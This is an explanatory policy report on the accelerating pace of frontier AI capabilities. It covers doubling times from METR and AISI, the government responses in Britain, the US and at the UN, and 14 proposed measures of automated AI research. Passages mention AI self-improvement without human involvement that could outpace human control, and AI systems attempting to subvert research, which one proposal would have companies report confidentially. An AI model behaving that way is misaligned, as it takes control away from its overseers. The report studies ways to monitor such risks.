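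The US government has also restricted particular models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that test results seem to have had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models, so a fast response is not necessarily based on measurements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US office for testing frontier models, had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but presidential advisers and business leaders shaped the outcome.

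### How public bodies measure the speed

AISI measures progress in hacking with a version of METR's 80% time horizon. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the doubling time was about eight months. The institute's staff halved this estimate in February 2026, to 4.7 months since late 2024, and published the new figure in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

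For about five months, anyone relying on AISI's public figure would have planned for much slower progress. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Part of the revision may come from a later starting point, as with METR's trend, because the February estimate begins with reasoning models.

By the time AISI published the 4.7-month figure, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

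The earlier trend is more secure. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the same 80% threshold. The two organisations use different tasks, so their results are unlikely to share every error, although they test many of the same models.

Old estimates of the rate of progress can stay in use in policy debates after better ones appear. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, gave doubling times of seven months for software and five for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is close to AISI's, but the software figure matches METR's long-run trend, which METR's more recent estimates had long since superseded.

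AISI also measures how long capabilities take to spread. According to its website, the hacking abilities of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that learns of a dangerous capability in a closed model may therefore have less than half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. None of the measures in the table took effect that soon after being proposed.

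The US has less public information of this kind. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. That funding doesn't give AISI power over companies, and its trends reports aren't meant to recommend policies, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, AISI's parent department.

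The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives many governments a review of the evidence. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. At METR's doubling rate for the period since 2023, the time horizon would have doubled almost three times between the two full editions.

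The first edition described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a capability may appear suddenly and leave them no time to prepare. The report pointed to early-warning systems and rules triggered by new evidence of risk as ways to ease this dilemma. Faster progress makes it worse, because gathering evidence takes about as long as before while AI changes more in that time.

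### What leaders said in late 2026

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that year.

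Guterres wanted governance to evolve as quickly as AI, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He also complained that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His argument rests on the speed of AI progress rather than on its acceleration, so it would be a reason to act even if AI had improved at a constant rate for years.

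Earlier in the year, Guterres had told the UN's new scientific panel on AI, "Never in the future will we move as slowly as we are moving now." Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* also quotes him as describing "a high level of acceleration", though he gave no figure. In June, the panel warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt", according to the UN.

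The UN has moved slowly compared with the technology. In September 2024, its members agreed to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. They launched it a year later and held the first meeting in July 2026. Over those 22 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have doubled about five times at the rate METR measured.

The British statement of 30 November relied more on measurements. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links his warning to AISI's shortening doubling times. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

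The immediate source for Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning that AI could outpace human control was a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is the clearest official use of acceleration as a warning, but the acceleration the directors saw was in the use of AI for research. They expected that use to speed up AI progress, perhaps as early as 2027.

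According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that they didn't know when or by how much progress would speed up. Shortages of computing power or data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty with ambiguous results. Many of the figures also came from the companies themselves. The directors worried that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, which leaves governments with outdated information.

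Britain responded 25 days after METR's report of 5 November, but other events may also explain the timing. A cyberattack had just forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools. He also told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham had been in office only since July, so the change of prime minister may explain part of the timing too. The letter shows that evidence about automated research reached him, but not how much it influenced the response.

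US President Trump rejected the case for international rules. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That month, AI company executives signed an agreement with him that focused mainly on self-regulation.

The Frontier Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July, would let the government suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Faster progress alone wouldn't meet that test. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

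### Fourteen measures of automated research

Governments could get earlier warning by monitoring what goes into AI research as well as the models that come out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this. Some are tests, such as how well AI does on research tasks with and without human partners. Others are records of activity inside a company, including how researchers spend their time, which actions AI systems can take without approval and how often AI-written work has defects.

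One proposal is for governments to start with confidential reports on the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power between activities, and the capital share of research spending. The capital share is the percentage of the research budget spent on computing. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on other research costs, mainly staff, the share is 75%. If computing spending rises to $9 billion and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%.

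A rising share could be an early sign that AI is replacing researchers, since a company pays for AI agents before their work appears in a new model. It could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company is training a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, if AI were playing a growing role in important decisions, that would be more worrying if defects in its work were also increasing.

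One of the measures tracks speed directly, through the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If a score that took 8 units of computing takes 4 a year later and 1 the year after that, efficiency has improved twofold and then fourfold. Someone would still have to show that the change wasn't noise, but this measure can detect progress that a compute threshold misses.

Anthropic already publishes the share of research tasks that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes its count of agent workdays per researcher, but the two figures can't be compared. A common definition would let a government check whether several companies were changing at once. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may hesitate to go first because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Companies would have less reason to hesitate if they reported confidentially and a government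 combined their reports into industry totals, but the public would learn less.

More measures also mean more false alarms. If each of the 14 measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 51%. Requiring three alarms in the same year before responding would cut the chance of responding to false alarms alone to 3%, but might delay the response to a real change.

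### The costs of acting early or late

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that early rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, because nobody yet understands the main risks well. Even pressure to follow voluntary standards can come too soon. But thorough research on the risks could take decades, so Karnofsky recommends starting with rough commitments and revising them often, as software companies do with their products.

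Laws are harder to revise than company policies. The EU needed 250 days to change dates in its AI Act, even though a deadline was approaching and there was broad agreement that the standards were late. A rule adopted after a false alarm could easily stay in force for as long, and companies would pay to comply with it in the meantime.

Hyperdimensional, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but raises a different objection. It argues that fear of self-improvement is producing policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. Developers have long used AI this way, so a rule against it would restrict ordinary research. It could also slow medical progress and weaken the United States against its competitors. This argument is strongest against bans and gives little reason to oppose a duty to report.

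How strong a signal must be to justify a response depends on how much harm the response itself would cause. With the false-alarm rate of 38% given earlier, one alarm raises the probability of acceleration from 20% to only 40%. At 40%, a measure that helps only if the acceleration is real is worth taking if, in that case, it would prevent at least 2.5 times as much harm as it causes. A letter to businesses or a confidential report could easily meet that threshold. A halt to development would need either much stronger evidence or a much larger danger.

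Fist and colleagues similarly want measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research never became dangerous, such as giving the government more information and technical staff. They also want the government to define in advance when automated research would pose severe risks. If AI crossed that threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

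In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They didn't ask for a pause. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

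The delay from waiting for firm evidence is easier to estimate. Establishing a change as large as the one in 2024 would take roughly six to 14 months. If a law then moved as fast as SB 53, which took about a year from introduction to entry into force, it would take effect 18 to 26 months after the change. At METR's rate since 2023, time horizons would grow 18- to 64-fold in that period. The wait would be about a year shorter if a legislature had already passed a law that applied once a trigger was met. Regulators would still have to decide, as Anthropic did with its own threshold, whether an estimate of 1.9 is close enough to two.
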